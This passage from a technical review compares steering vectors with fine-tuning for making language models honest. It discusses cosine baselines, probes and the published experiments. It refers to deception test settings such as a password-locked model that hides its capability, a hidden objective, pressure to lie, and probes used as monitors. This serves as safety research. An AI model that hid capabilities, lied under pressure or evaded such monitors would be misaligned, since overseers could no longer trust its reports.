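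A badly chosen steering strength can hide an effect. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* describes the reverse experiment. It adds a dishonesty direction to an honest model and counts wrong answers on held-out TruthfulQA questions. In a pilot, the effects were negligible or inconsistent across models, which led to a new procedure for setting the strength.

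Anthropic's confession data resemble MASK, which should help steering as well as fine-tuning, because the system prompt behind Anthropic's steering vector came from the same data. Fine-tuning may still benefit more, since it uses thousands of varied examples rather than one pair. Wang and colleagues could check this by comparing the two methods' average gains over the four settings other than MASK.

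### What the averages hide

Two methods can have the same average score but correct different lies. On the smaller Qwen3 model, fine-tuning left 26.8 percent of the facts unrecovered, and steering's gain was 13 points. The facts that steering newly recovered could all be among those that fine-tuning also recovered, or all among those it missed, and the table would be the same. The single-direction claim predicts a large overlap, and checking this requires question-by-question results.

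An average over settings can also mislead. A method that raises the score by 50 points in one of Anthropic's five settings and leaves the others unchanged has the same average gain as one that raises every score by 10. Results did vary by setting. On the hidden objective, fine-tuning reached 36 percent honesty and prompting only 10 percent, though prompts did well elsewhere. The best combination of fine-tuning and prompting scored near or above 80 percent on MASK, harm pressure and the secret constraint, but in the password-locked model it recovered only 58 percent of the unlocked model's performance.

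Averaging over models would be even more misleading. Steering recovered 182 percent of fine-tuning's gain in honesty score on one Qwen3 model and 38 percent on the other. The mean of 110 percent would suggest that steering nearly matches fine-tuning, which it did on neither model.

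## Measurements of the angle between fine-tuning shifts and honesty directions

Steering and fine-tuning may change a model's internals differently even if both lead it to answer the same questions honestly. Researchers can check by representing the fine-tuning shift as a vector and measuring its angle to an extracted honesty direction. The result depends on which vectors and baseline they choose.

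### Turning a weight update into a vector

The usual choice is the mean fine-tuning shift, which averages the shift over n texts at a fixed layer and token:

δ̄ = (1/n) Σ [h_tuned(xᵢ) − h_original(xᵢ)].

The original and fine-tuned models have to read identical text. If each wrote its own answer, the difference between their activations would include the effect of the different words. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by measuring the shift at the marker where the assistant's reply begins. The paper studies why a model develops a preference for cats after fine-tuning on number sequences generated by a copy of itself that was told to love cats.

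The average shift depends on the prompts used to measure it. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, used 115 neutral prompts to track how fine-tuning moved four models along directions for seven traits, including honesty. Neutral prompts are suitable for detecting broad changes but could miss a shift that occurs mainly on prompts that tempt the model to lie.

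Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, trained LoRA adapters on 18 models and split each fine-tuning shift into the mean shift and a remainder. The mean accounted for 83 percent of the shifts' squared length on 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks, and 71 percent on nine behaviors, such as answering in a given language or persona. The mean was a fair summary of the shifts in these cases, but none of them involved honesty training.

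Researchers can also use the main direction of the shifts, the line that captures the largest share of their squared length. Prompts with no shift don't affect it, and shifts in opposite directions don't cancel out. But this direction has no sign, so it doesn't show whether training pushed toward honesty or away from it.

Researchers can read directions from a LoRA's weights without running any text. For a rank-one update baᵀ, the output direction is b. But b alone doesn't determine the strength or sign of the change, or account for the effects of other matrices and later layers. At higher ranks, the columns of B aren't unique, because different pairs of B and A can have the same product.

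Recording the vectors that the adapter adds while the model processes real text avoids some of these problems. Wang and colleagues did this for Gemma's risk-taking adapter. They used only the last 20 tokens of each passage because the vectors were sometimes unusually long at very early tokens.

### What a cosine measures

The cosine similarity of a shift δ and an honesty direction v is

cos(δ, v) = δᵀv / (‖δ‖‖v‖).

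The squared cosine of the angle between the fine-tuning shift δ and the honesty direction v is the share of δ's squared length that lies along v. For example, if v = (1, 0) and δ = (1, √3), the squared length of δ is 1 + 3 = 4, of which 1 lies along v. The cosine is 1/2, and its square is 1/4, or 25 percent. A cosine of 0.1 means that 1 percent of the squared length lies along v.

For a mean shift, this percentage leaves out the variation between texts. If the mean accounts for 83 percent of the squared length of all the shifts and has a cosine of 0.5 with v, at least 0.83 × 0.25, or about 21 percent, of the total lies along v. The figure may be higher, because the individual shifts' deviations from the mean may also have a component along v.

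Gröger and colleagues give some idea of how squared length relates to behavioral effect. For each of nine behaviors, they trained a constant vector per layer and then rotated it away from its trained direction. Half of the gain remained after a rotation of 50 degrees, which leaves 64 percent of the vector's length along the trained direction. Half also remained when they kept the direction and shrank the vector to 61 percent of its length. The component at right angles to the trained direction therefore seems to have neither helped nor hurt much.

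Rotating a vector toward the one for another trait reduced the gain more, leaving only half of it at 26 degrees (a cosine of 0.90). So vectors with the same cosine to the original can produce quite different behavior, depending on what makes up the rest of the vector.

### Chance level for random vectors

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to a right angle. If v points along the first axis, its cosine with a random vector of length 1 is that vector's first coordinate. The squares of the random vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/d. Each coordinate averages 0, so its standard deviation is 1/√d. For d = 4,096, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016.

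Many papers average absolute cosines over layers, so the average expected by chance is above zero. *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026) gives this chance level as about √(2/(πd)) for vectors of dimension d, or 0.012 at d = 4,096.

The cosine between a fine-tuning shift and an honesty direction can be far above chance even when their overlap is negligible. At this width, a cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero, yet 99 percent of the shift's squared length is orthogonal to the honesty direction.

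### Stricter baselines

Random vectors in the full 8,192-dimensional space are too easy a comparison because real activations effectively use far fewer dimensions, under 100 in Ying and colleagues' data. The cosine between two random vectors confined to the same 100 dimensions would have a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.011.

Unrelated fine-tuning can also produce cosines of this size. Blank and colleagues took each model with a preference, such as loving cats, and compared its mean shift with a vector for that preference extracted beforehand from the original model. As a control, they fine-tuned on number sequences from a copy with a neutral instruction. The control shifts had cosines of about 0.1 with the preference vectors, although they had expected values near zero. For Qwen2.5-7B, one of their two models, 0.1 is six times the standard deviation of the cosine between random vectors.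 A cosine of 0.1 between an honesty fine-tuning shift and an honesty vector would therefore be weak evidence that the two are related.

Nghiem and colleagues found a larger effect. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, training on grade-school mathematics and training on harmful medical advice moved the seven trait scores in the same direction, with a cosine of about 0.98 to a common axis, and differed only in how far they moved them. With only seven scores, the cosines between random vectors have a standard deviation of 0.38, but 0.98 is still unusually high. In the Mistral and Qwen models, the shifts from harmless training were less aligned with the axis.

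The right control is a model trained on the same prompts with different answers. Nghiem and colleagues paired reckless advice about extreme sports with harmless answers to the same questions and trained separate models on each set. Training on the harmless answers still moved Llama 72 percent as far as training on the reckless ones, and Qwen 65 percent as far. For honesty, a researcher could train one model on confessions and another on ordinary answers to the same prompts, and measure the difference between the two models on fixed text, which would cancel whatever both kinds of training added.

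Directions for other concepts are another baseline. In all four models, the directions for desirable traits had positive cosines with one another, so a shift toward helpfulness would also look like a shift toward honesty. Verbosity and apology are useful comparisons because confessions may be longer or more apologetic than denials.

Suppose honesty training produces a shift that has a cosine of 0.30 with an honesty vector. In 4,096 dimensions, this is 19 standard deviations above chance. But if training on ordinary chat produces a shift that has a cosine of 0.22 with the same vector, and the honesty-trained model's shift has a cosine of 0.35 with a helpfulness vector, much of the similarity may have little to do with honesty.

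#### Consistent shifts are not good evidence of learning

The same caution applies to the claim that fine-tuning shifts every input in the same direction. On the reasoning and knowledge tasks, the average cosine between an individual shift and the mean shift was 0.91 for Gröger and colleagues' trained adapters and 0.84 for adapters with random weights, so a high cosine alone is not strong evidence for a constant vector. On the nine behaviors, the average was 0.84 for trained adapters and 0.66 for random ones.

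The shifts are probably consistent across prompts because activations at the last token of a prompt have a lot in common. If μ is their average, an update ΔW changes the output for an input z by ΔWμ, which is the same for every input, plus ΔW(z − μ), which depends on the input. When μ is large, the shared term dominates even if ΔW is random. So highly consistent shifts may reflect the model's activations more than what it learned in training.

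The trained and random adapters differed much more in the direction of their shifts. Gröger and colleagues separately trained constant vectors for the same tasks. The trained adapters' mean shifts had an average cosine of 0.64 with these vectors, compared with 0.06 for random adapters.

#### How high a cosine can be expected to go

A cosine of 1 is usually an unrealistic target. The constant vectors in Gröger and colleagues' comparison performed about as well as the adapters, but the cosine was only 0.64. *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* reports a cosine of 0.42 between the weight updates of adapters trained on the same model and task from different random seeds.

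Researchers can set a realistic upper limit for the cosine between the fine-tuning shift and the honesty vector. They can fine-tune twice with different seeds, extract the honesty vector from two separate sets of prompts, and measure the cosine within each pair. If the shifts from two honesty-trained models have a cosine of only 0.6, a cosine of 0.5 between a shift and the honesty vector is a close match.

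#### Which model supplies the honesty vector

Researchers usually extract the honesty vector from the original model, but fine-tuning could rotate it. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that the directions separating true from false statements were very similar before and after ordinary post-training, and that a classifier trained on the base model still worked on the post-trained versions. Because these results concern plain statements, they are compatible with the change in sycophantic lying that Ying and colleagues found.

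The change in sycophantic lying is the more relevant result for a model trained to confess or to resist pressure. Researchers could extract the vector from both the original and the fine-tuned model and report both angles to see whether the choice of model affects the result.

### Tuning toward the vector and tuning on answers

Ackerman (2024), in *Representation Tuning*, made an early comparison using Llama-2-13b-chat, a weak model by current standards. The honesty vector came from true and false statements. In the honest examples the model had the instruction to be honest and the correct label, and in the dishonest ones it had the instruction to be dishonest and the wrong label. Ackerman then fine-tuned the model in two ways:

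- The "honesty-tuned" model's training rewarded activations in layers 11 to 17 for pointing along the vector, with a smaller weight on giving the right answer.
- The "truth-tuned" model's training rewarded only the right answer, a choice between A and B.

Ackerman measured the cosine between the models' activations and the honesty vector on TruthfulQA questions. The original model showed moderate alignment around the start of its answer. The honesty-tuned model showed strong alignment at the layers targeted in training. The truth-tuned model showed less alignment than the original, although it judged simple factual claims slightly better. Ackerman suggests that it produced correct answers by a different mechanism.

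As with LoRRA, the honesty-tuned model's alignment with the honesty direction reflects its training objective. Only the truth-tuned model is informative, and its result seems to count against the single-direction claim, or at least against this particular direction. There are two reasons to give this result little weight.

The truth-tuned model did not become clearly more honest. On 21 prompts that offered a reason to lie, such as selling holidays at a resort with many complaints, GPT-4 rated its answers more honest than the original model's in 38 percent of cases and less honest in 14 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. For the honesty-tuned model, the figures were 76 and 10 percent. If training on answers taught the model a little more about facts and nothing about honesty, its activations would not be expected to move along an honesty vector.

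The other reason is that Ackerman compared the vector with the activations themselves, not with the fine-tuning shift. Suppose an activation has length 10 and a component of 1 along the honesty vector, so its cosine with that vector is 0.1. If training adds a vector of length 1 that points along the honesty vector, the cosine of the activation rises only to about 0.2, although the cosine of the shift is 1. The activation's cosine could fall if training also made the activations longer in other directions. We therefore can't infer the angle of the shift from the lower alignment in the truth-tuned model.

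### Models trained to answer rightly or wrongly

Vahideh Zolfaghari's *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (May 2026) uses more careful controls. For each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, Zolfaghari trained an "honest" LoRA variant on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and a "dishonest" variant on plausible wrong answers, keeping the other settings the same. Zolfaghari then tested whether linear probes could distinguish the two variants' activations.

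The probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 within the first three layers in four of the models, and 0.9997 at layer 23 in Pythia-1.4B. Probes trained on TruthfulQA also worked on MMLU questions, with an AUROC of at least 0.993 in those four models and 0.913 in Pythia.

The honesty direction Zolfaghari used for these scores is the difference between the average activations on the honest and dishonest sets. Because the two sets contain different answers, this direction mixes the effect of fine-tuning with the effect of processing true rather than false answers. Even before fine-tuning, probes could separate the two sets of activations with an AUROC of about 0.72 to 0.84. A single model gives identical activations for identical text, so this separation must come from the different answers.

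#### The fingerprint of fine-tuning

Zolfaghari also checked whether the probes had learned to recognize which adapter was running, by training two more adapters for each model on random subsets of data unrelated to the honest/dishonest distinction. After Zolfaghari corrected an initial leak of near-duplicate activations between the training and test sets, probes could still tell the two adapters apart with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onward.

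A probe may therefore be able to perfectly distinguish any two fine-tuned models, whatever they learned, so near-perfect separation of an honest and a dishonest variant is not evidence that the probe detects honesty. Zolfaghari then measured the angle between this "fingerprint" direction and the honesty direction. The table compares the average absolute cosine across layers with the level expected for random vectors of the same dimension.

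| Model | Width d | Measured cosine | Expected by chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 0.038 | 0.012 | 3.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3,584 | 0.040 | 0.013 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 0.034 | 0.013 | 2.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 0.048 | 0.017 | 2.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.9 |

In four models the overlap is about three times the chance level, and in Pythia it is at chance. The largest cosine, 0.048, means that only 0.2 percent of the fingerprint's squared length lies along the honesty direction, so the two are almost entirely separate. Removing the fingerprint direction still raised the honesty probes' log-loss, a measure of how far their predicted probabilities are from the right answers, by 4 to 23 percent.

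These numbers compare the honesty direction with the difference between two unrelated adapters, so a low value counts in favor of the honesty direction. It does not show that honesty fine-tuning is at right angles to honesty. The control cannot detect a drift common to all fine-tuning, like the one Nghiem and colleagues observed, because each direction is the difference between two fine-tuned models and anything that all fine-tuning adds cancels out.

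#### Paraphrases

The honesty direction failed on reworded questions, which seem like an easier test than the move from TruthfulQA to MMLU. Zolfaghari reworded 106 held-out TruthfulQA questions by swapping words, changing the sentence structure, or translating them into another language and back. The AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 in every model. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends heavily on the wording of the training questions.

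If the direction were tied to the wording of the questions, its almost perfect transfer to school chemistry and philosophy would be odd. The probe may instead have mostly learned to recognize two particular adapters. It would then succeed on any text processed with them, including MMLU, and could fail on newly trained adapters whatever the wording. Zolfaghari lost the original computing environment, and the adapters in the paraphrase experiment may have had different settings from those in the main one. This is speculative, but either explanation makes the direction a poor candidate for a general honesty direction.

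#### Effective rank

Zolfaghari reported a difference between model families in effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions over which the activations spread. The lowest effective rank at any layer was 1.06 in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and 2.6 in Pythia, but 60 in Gemma-2-2B and 94 in Gemma-2-9B.

The low ranks are weak evidence that Llama and Qwen have a single honesty direction. Zolfaghari calculated the rank from the honest and dishonest activations together, so it reflects all the variation between texts, not only differences in honesty. A few coordinates with very large values could also bring the rank close to 1, and in at least one layer the top 1 percent of dimensions held 99.9 percent of the energy.

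#### The steering test

In the steering test, Zolfaghari added the dishonesty direction at strengths from −2 to 2 times the average length of the activations and scored 60 held-out answers at each strength. If the direction controlled dishonesty, wrong answers should have become steadily more common as the strength rose.

This did not happen in any model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of wrong answers rose from 53 percent without steering to 78 percent at a strength of −1 and 80 percent at +1. Steering toward honesty and steering toward dishonesty had the same effect, which suggests that both simply damaged the model. In the examples Zolfaghari read, steered models often repeated the same word or short string dozens of times. The scoring method, which checked whether an answer resembled the correct or the incorrect reference answer, can't handle such text. In the other models, the gap between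 the two extremes was at most 5 percentage points, less than the standard error of a single measurement.

The choice of layer probably made failure more likely. Zolfaghari steered where the probes worked best, at layers 1 to 3 in every model except Pythia. But probes could also tell unrelated adapters apart at those layers, so their accuracy there isn't evidence that those layers determine whether the model is honest. Herbster and colleagues' best layers were much later. The steering was also very strong, since even a strength of 1 adds a vector as long as the activation itself. Zolfaghari draws no causal conclusion from the test.

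The study has two further limits as evidence on the single-direction claim. Its models learned to give correct or incorrect answers, but it didn't check what they represented as true, so it concerns accuracy at least as much as honesty. It also doesn't compare its direction with an honesty vector extracted independently from the original model.

### A comparison with an independently extracted direction

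Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuning shifts with steering directions in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, where honesty was one of 11 tasks. For the honesty task, they prompted the model to answer a multiple-choice question from MMLU incorrectly but convincingly. They then trained a rank-one LoRA in every block on ten examples in which the model gives the correct answer anyway. This resembles honesty fine-tuning because the model learns to state what it presumably believes despite an instruction to lie.

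To extract the direction, the researchers trained a probe on the original model's activations to distinguish prompts that ask for correct answers from prompts that ask for incorrect ones. A fixed push along this direction raised the share of correct answers by an average of 36 percentage points across four models, so the direction does affect the behavior. They then calculated the absolute cosine between this direction and the LoRA's output direction in each block. They also compared the LoRA's direction with that of ReFT, a method that used the same examples to train a small change to the activations instead of the weights.

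| Model | LoRA and extracted direction | LoRA and ReFT | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.013 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.009 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.012 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.018 |

The LoRA's directions were almost orthogonal to the extracted contrastive honesty direction, with cosines barely above chance. Taken alone, this would be evidence that fine-tuning a model to answer truthfully does not shift it along that direction.

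The LoRA and ReFT columns weaken that reading. Both methods were trained on the same ten examples with the same objective, yet the cosines between their directions were only 0.03 to 0.04. On this task, the output direction in a block seems to depend mostly on the details of training, so it would be unlikely to match any direction extracted in advance.

Another experiment by Hsu and colleagues suggests why. They fixed a random direction in each block and trained only how strongly to push along it, letting the strength vary with the input. Correct answers rose by about 56 points, compared with 57 for the extracted direction under the same procedure. With a constant strength, random directions gained only 8 to 19 points. A rank-one LoRA also has a variable strength, so training may be able to use almost any direction. That would fit version 2 of the claim within each block (one direction, variable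 strength), but the direction itself would be nearly meaningless.

Hsu and colleagues also tested whether the learned directions could serve as monitors. They projected activations onto each direction and tried to detect the relevant concept, such as a request for a correct answer. Averaged over blocks and tasks, LoRA directions were 70 to 74 percent accurate, random directions 66 to 68 percent, and extracted directions 93 to 97 percent. At the best block, even random directions averaged 85 to 96 percent. Monitoring a fine-tuned model with one number per token would work much better with the extracted direction than with the LoRA direction, and either would need random directions as a baseline.

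The output directions also don't capture interactions between blocks. A change to one block's output alters the input to every later block, so the total shift in the residual stream could point toward honesty even if no single block's change does. Checking this would require the mean fine-tuning shift on fixed text, which Hsu and colleagues did not report. Casademunt and colleagues' Qwen3 experiments already include honesty-trained adapters and two honesty vectors for the same models, so measuring the shift there would take little new training beyond a control adapter.

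## Experiments that take the vector from the fine-tuned model

An extracted honesty vector may fail to reproduce the effects of fine-tuning even though some other single vector would succeed. A stronger test takes the vector from the fine-tuned model and adds it to the original one, so the result no longer depends on how well a researcher chose contrastive prompts. There are two ways to obtain such a vector:

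- **Averaging** uses the mean fine-tuning shift.
- **Fitting** uses gradient descent to find the vector that makes the original model imitate the fine-tuned one most closely.

Some experiments instead train a vector from scratch on the data or reward that fine-tuning would have used. These experiments can show that a constant vector is enough to produce a behavior, but they can't show how fine-tuning produces it, because they involve no fine-tuned model.

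Kunda and colleagues' first-order steering is a variant of averaging for LoRAs. They report that the resulting vectors control behaviors more accurately than other steering methods, both individually and in combination. Measuring how much of the fine-tuning gain the vectors recover would also require comparing the steered model with the fine-tuned one.

Averaging the activation shifts can give a very different vector from fitting one. Suppose honesty training shifts activations by (1, 2) on one tempting prompt and by (1, 0) on three harmless ones. The first coordinate affects only the model's tone. The second starts at 0, and the model confesses on the tempting prompt once it reaches 2. The average shift is (1, 0.5), which changes the tone on every prompt but never produces a confession. Multiplying the average by four would produce the confession, but with four times the change in tone.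 Fitting could find (1, 2), which also produces the confession. It does no harm on the other prompts if later layers ignore the second coordinate when there is nothing to confess.

### The clearest example: image and video generators

Meral and colleagues' November 2026 study compares the two methods most thoroughly. It concerns diffusion transformers, which generate an image or video by starting from noise and removing it in steps. At each step the model predicts a "velocity", which determines how the noisy picture changes next. The researchers took eight public models improved by reinforcement learning (RL) and tried to reproduce each improvement by adding constant vectors to the corresponding model from before RL.

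For the averaged vectors, they subtracted the original model's block outputs from the RL-tuned model's and averaged over tokens, prompts and steps. They worked through the blocks in order, with the earlier vectors already in place, so that they counted no change twice. For the fitted vectors, they minimized the average of

‖velocity of steered model − velocity of RL-tuned model‖².

Fitting the vectors did not use the reward that RL had optimized, so the steered model could get a higher reward only by imitating the tuned model. The table shows the share of RL's gain that each kind of vector recovered.

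| Model | What RL rewarded | Averaged (%) | Fitted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M (images) | Human preference | 61.0 | 90.8 |
| SD3.5-M, without a penalty for drifting from the original | Human preference | 70.8 | 95.2 |
| SD3.5-M | Legible text | 21.5 | 94.4 |
| SD3.5-M | Correct composition | 12.2 | 95.9 |
| FLUX.1-dev (images) | Human preference | 64.7 | 90.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev, all weights tuned | Human preference | 79.0 | 96.3 |
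| Wan2.1-1.3B (video) | Human preference | 59.3 | 111.9 |
| Wan2.2-5B (video) | Rule-checked tasks | 60.8 | 89.8 |

The fitted vectors show that a constant shift explains more than a little of what RL taught the model about text and composition, which the averaged vectors alone would not have shown.

However, these are sets of vectors rather than single vectors. SD3.5-M has 188, because each of the 47 block outputs has four vectors, one for each combination of early or late steps and passes with or without the prompt. A smaller set of 23 vectors, applied only to text tokens in the early steps of the pass with the prompt, still recovered 89.5 percent of the gain on legible text and 73.7 percent on human preference.

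#### What the averages miss

The averaged vectors failed for different reasons on different tasks. For human preference on SD3.5-M, they pointed in nearly the right direction but were too short. When Meral and colleagues scaled them to the length of the fitted vectors, the share of the gain recovered rose from 61 to 79 percent.

For legible text, the averaged vectors pointed in the wrong direction. The researchers split the fitted vectors into a part along the averaged vectors and a part orthogonal to them, and the orthogonal part alone kept 96 percent of the fitted vectors' gain.

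The part of the fitted vectors orthogonal to the averaged ones may be very small. In a shorter run of the same fit, the fitted vectors had a cosine of 0.97 with the averaged vectors they started from, so only about 6 percent of their squared length was orthogonal to the average. If the longer run was similar, this small part produced almost all of the behavior. An honesty vector could likewise account for nearly all of the length of a fine-tuning shift and still leave out the part that makes the model honest.

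The researchers also ran the text fit starting from zero. It reached nearly the same gain (0.317 against 0.324), but the cosine between the two sets of vectors was only 0.33. The difference comes mostly from the averaged vectors that the first fit started with. The change that fitting made to those vectors had a cosine of 0.90 with the vectors fitted from zero, so both fits found roughly the same useful component. The first fit also kept a long component from the averaged vectors that did little to improve the fit to the text.

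#### Whether the match is more than a similar score

Meral and colleagues checked more than the average reward, because a steered model can get the same reward as a fine-tuned one in a different way.

In a prompt-by-prompt comparison, the steered model succeeded in 91.4 percent of the composition cases where the original model had failed and the RL-tuned model had succeeded. The RL-tuned model succeeded in 93.3 percent of them when it started from different noise. For legible text, the figures were 75.3 percent for the steered model and 71.6 percent for the RL-tuned model. The two models therefore fix largely the same failures. Published comparisons of honesty steering and honesty fine-tuning don't establish that those two methods fix the same failures.

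The steered model also showed nearly the same side effects as the model trained on human preference. Training had reduced the variation in color to 55.0 percent of the original model's and the diversity of images for a given prompt to 51.7 percent. In the steered model, the figures were 54.2 and 52.2 percent. An equivalent test for Qwen3-32B would check whether a fitted vector also raises its rate of false confessions, as honesty training did.

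In the most direct test of mechanism, the image tokens of the text-tuned model attended to text keys and values from a steered original model. The text-tuned model kept 95.2 percent of its gain when the steering vectors were fitted to it, compared with 44.0 percent when they were fitted to the preference-tuned model.

Two controls show how much of a match to expect by chance. Random vectors of the same length lowered the human-preference score by 4.7 points, whereas the fitted vectors raised it by 1.4. The other control replaced part of each RL-trained adapter with random numbers and fitted vectors to the result. For the preference adapter, these vectors removed 44 percent of the mismatch in velocity, compared with 87 percent for vectors fitted to the real adapter. For the text adapter, the figures were 33 and 69 percent. A fitted vector can evidently reproduce a good part of even a meaningless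 weight change, so a test on an honesty-trained model would need a similar baseline.

#### How much an input-dependent shift adds

A LoRA with as many parameters as the vectors had no detectable advantage over them on the image models or Wan2.2, and did worse on Wan2.1. So at that size, letting the strength vary with the input didn't help. The RL-trained adapters kept only 43 percent of their gain on human preference and 63 percent of their gain on text when cut to rank one. A weight update can therefore need a rank above one even when constant vectors reproduce most of its effect.

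Meral and colleagues also trained the vectors from scratch with RL. These vectors recovered 103.6 percent of the gain on human preference and 104.6 percent of the gain on text. Constant vectors can therefore recover the full gain, and the fitted vectors fell a few points short because of how they were fitted.

Constant vectors did worse when supervised training had taught the model something new. One test used DreamBooth, which teaches an image model to draw a particular person or object from a few pictures. For six fictional people, fitted vectors recovered 68 to 83 percent of the gain in facial likeness, while a LoRA of the same size recovered 81 to 91 percent. The vectors captured the general appearance of a new subject but missed details such as the painted face of a toy cat.

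The RL and DreamBooth experiments differ both in training method and in whether the model had to learn something new, so they don't show which difference matters. Honesty fine-tuning is usually supervised, like DreamBooth, but it isn't supposed to teach the model new facts. If learning something new is what matters, honesty fine-tuning should be closer to the RL cases. This is only a weak reason for optimism about the single-direction claim, because image generators and language models may differ in other ways.

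### Averaged and trained vectors in language models

Wang and colleagues' experiments on Gemma, a language model, serve as a version of the averaging test for supervised training. Besides risk-taking, they studied a model trained on examples of a function, such as f(x) = 3x + 2, that was identified only by a code name. To test whether the learning generalized, they checked whether the model could describe the function in words or code. In each task, the vectors added by a single-layer LoRA lay almost along one line.

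To turn the LoRA into a steering vector, they recorded what it added at the last 20 tokens of a training example, scaled those 20 vectors to length 1, and either averaged them or used the first principal component. They then set the steering vector's length to the average projection of the recorded vectors onto its direction. On the function task, these vectors matched the LoRA in early layers but gave more variable results and generalized less well. Vectors trained from scratch matched or outperformed the LoRA on every task without a trigger. As in the image models, averaging captured part of the useful change and optimization captured more of it.

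The averaged vector's partial success also helps distinguish version 1 of the claim (a constant vector) from version 2 (one direction, variable strength). The cosines alone don't show whether the LoRA pushed the same way at every token, but if it had pushed one way at some tokens and the opposite way at others, the scaled vectors would have largely canceled when averaged. This evidence comes from one training example, so the LoRA might behave differently on other prompts.

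Wang and colleagues compared the vector from the model trained to make safe choices with the output vectors of individual tokens. The closest matches included "cautious", "lowering", and words for "reduce" in several languages. The vectors for the other tasks had no obvious meaning.

Two features of these experiments make a simple result more likely. First, the adapter could change only one layer, whereas honesty fine-tuning usually changes many. On the function task, an adapter on all layers mostly failed the broader test, apparently because it overfitted, so a vector had little generalization to reproduce. Second, in the code-name tasks, the researchers added the trained vector only at the code name's tokens, and honesty tests offer no such precise guide to where to steer.

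#### Vectors trained for mathematics

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, tested whether constant vectors could replace RL on mathematics. They froze each model and trained one vector per layer, which they added at every token. For comparison, they trained all the weights of a second copy with the same reward. The table gives accuracy on the MATH dataset after training on it.

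| Model | Original (%) | Vectors only (%) | All weights (%) | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 51.4 | 44.5 | 116% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8 | 22.1 | 27.4 | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5 | 50.8 | 52.4 | 92% |

The vectors also generalized well. After training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the vectors-only models outscored the fully trained ones on MATH in three of the four cases. Sinii and colleagues suggest that training so few parameters protected against overfitting.

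Part of the gain may be superficial. The reward required the answer to be inside a particular formatting command, so the two models that started near zero may have improved partly by learning the format. Similarly, a vector might recover much of the gain from honesty fine-tuning by making a model use the usual form of a confession.

The tokens nearest the trained vectors also had recognizable themes. In the Llama Instruct model trained on GSM8K, the layer-17 vector was closest to tokens such as "correctness", "precision" and "confirmation". Similar tokens could also be nearest to an honesty vector, so they are poor evidence of whether a vector represents honesty or accuracy in mathematics.

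### Adding and subtracting a preference-training vector

In D-STEER, Raina and colleagues tried to both reproduce and reverse fine-tuning. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO (preference training) on two datasets of human judgments about helpful and harmless answers. They then averaged the shift that fine-tuning produced at the final layer across held-out prompts. Most individual shifts had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with this average, and the second-largest singular value of the shifts was typically less than a tenth of the largest.

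They then subtracted a vector from the DPO model's final-layer activations. As they increased the strength, the model's preference scores fell steadily, and at a strength of about 1 it behaved almost like the original model. Adding a vector to the original model improved its ratings for alignment and made it less toxic. Beyond a moderate strength, the answers began to drift from their original meaning.

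The two tests may not have used the same vector, because Raina and colleagues define it in two ways. In the adding test, it is the difference between the output vectors of a preferred and a rejected token. The subtracting test uses an average over the dataset, which they define elsewhere as the mean of the measured shifts. Only the mean shift comes from the fine-tuned model, so the adding test doesn't clearly show that the mean shift can produce the behavior. The researchers report the results of both tests as curves without exact scores and describe no control with a random vector.

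The high cosines are also less striking given that Gröger and colleagues found an average of 0.84 for adapters with random weights, though on different models and tasks.

The result has limited implications for honesty because the vector is added at the final layer. If we ignore the normalization before the output, a constant vector there changes each token's score by a fixed amount, whatever the prompt. This might make apologies more common and insults rarer, which could account for much of a preference score, but it can't favor "yes" on some prompts and "no" on others, as honesty requires.

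Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, instead intervened in the middle layers, replacing one layer's activations in the base Llama-3.2-1B with those of the instruction-tuned version. Chaudhury then measured how much this favored the answer people preferred in each pair. A reconstruction of the tuned activations from only four principal components had nearly the same effect as the full activations (161.6 against 160.3). But the components describe the tuned model's activations as a whole, not how fine-tuning changed them, and the experiment used one pair of models and 80 pairs of answers. It is therefore at most weak evidence for version 3 (a few directions). It also doesn't test a constant vector, because the replacement differed for every text.

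### How steering and fine-tuning generalize

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) compared how far each method's effects spread beyond the training topic in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* Models trained to give unsafe medical advice also give unsafe advice on other subjects, such as home repairs. The researchers measured the rate of unsafe answers in both domains and put the rates on a probit scale, which converts a percentage into standard deviations of a normal distribution. When they plotted the rates against each other, the points from five models and many training settings lay close to one line (R² = 0.97 for medical advice and home repairs).

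The slope of the line measures how readily the behavior spreads. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers, the slope was 0.63, and when they trained only the last three, it was 0.37. Suppose 20 percent of home-repair answers are unsafe before training, and training raises the rate of unsafe medical answers from 50 to 84 percent, which is one unit on the probit scale. The home-repair rate would then rise to 42 percent with a slope of 0.63 and to 32 percent with a slope of 0.37.

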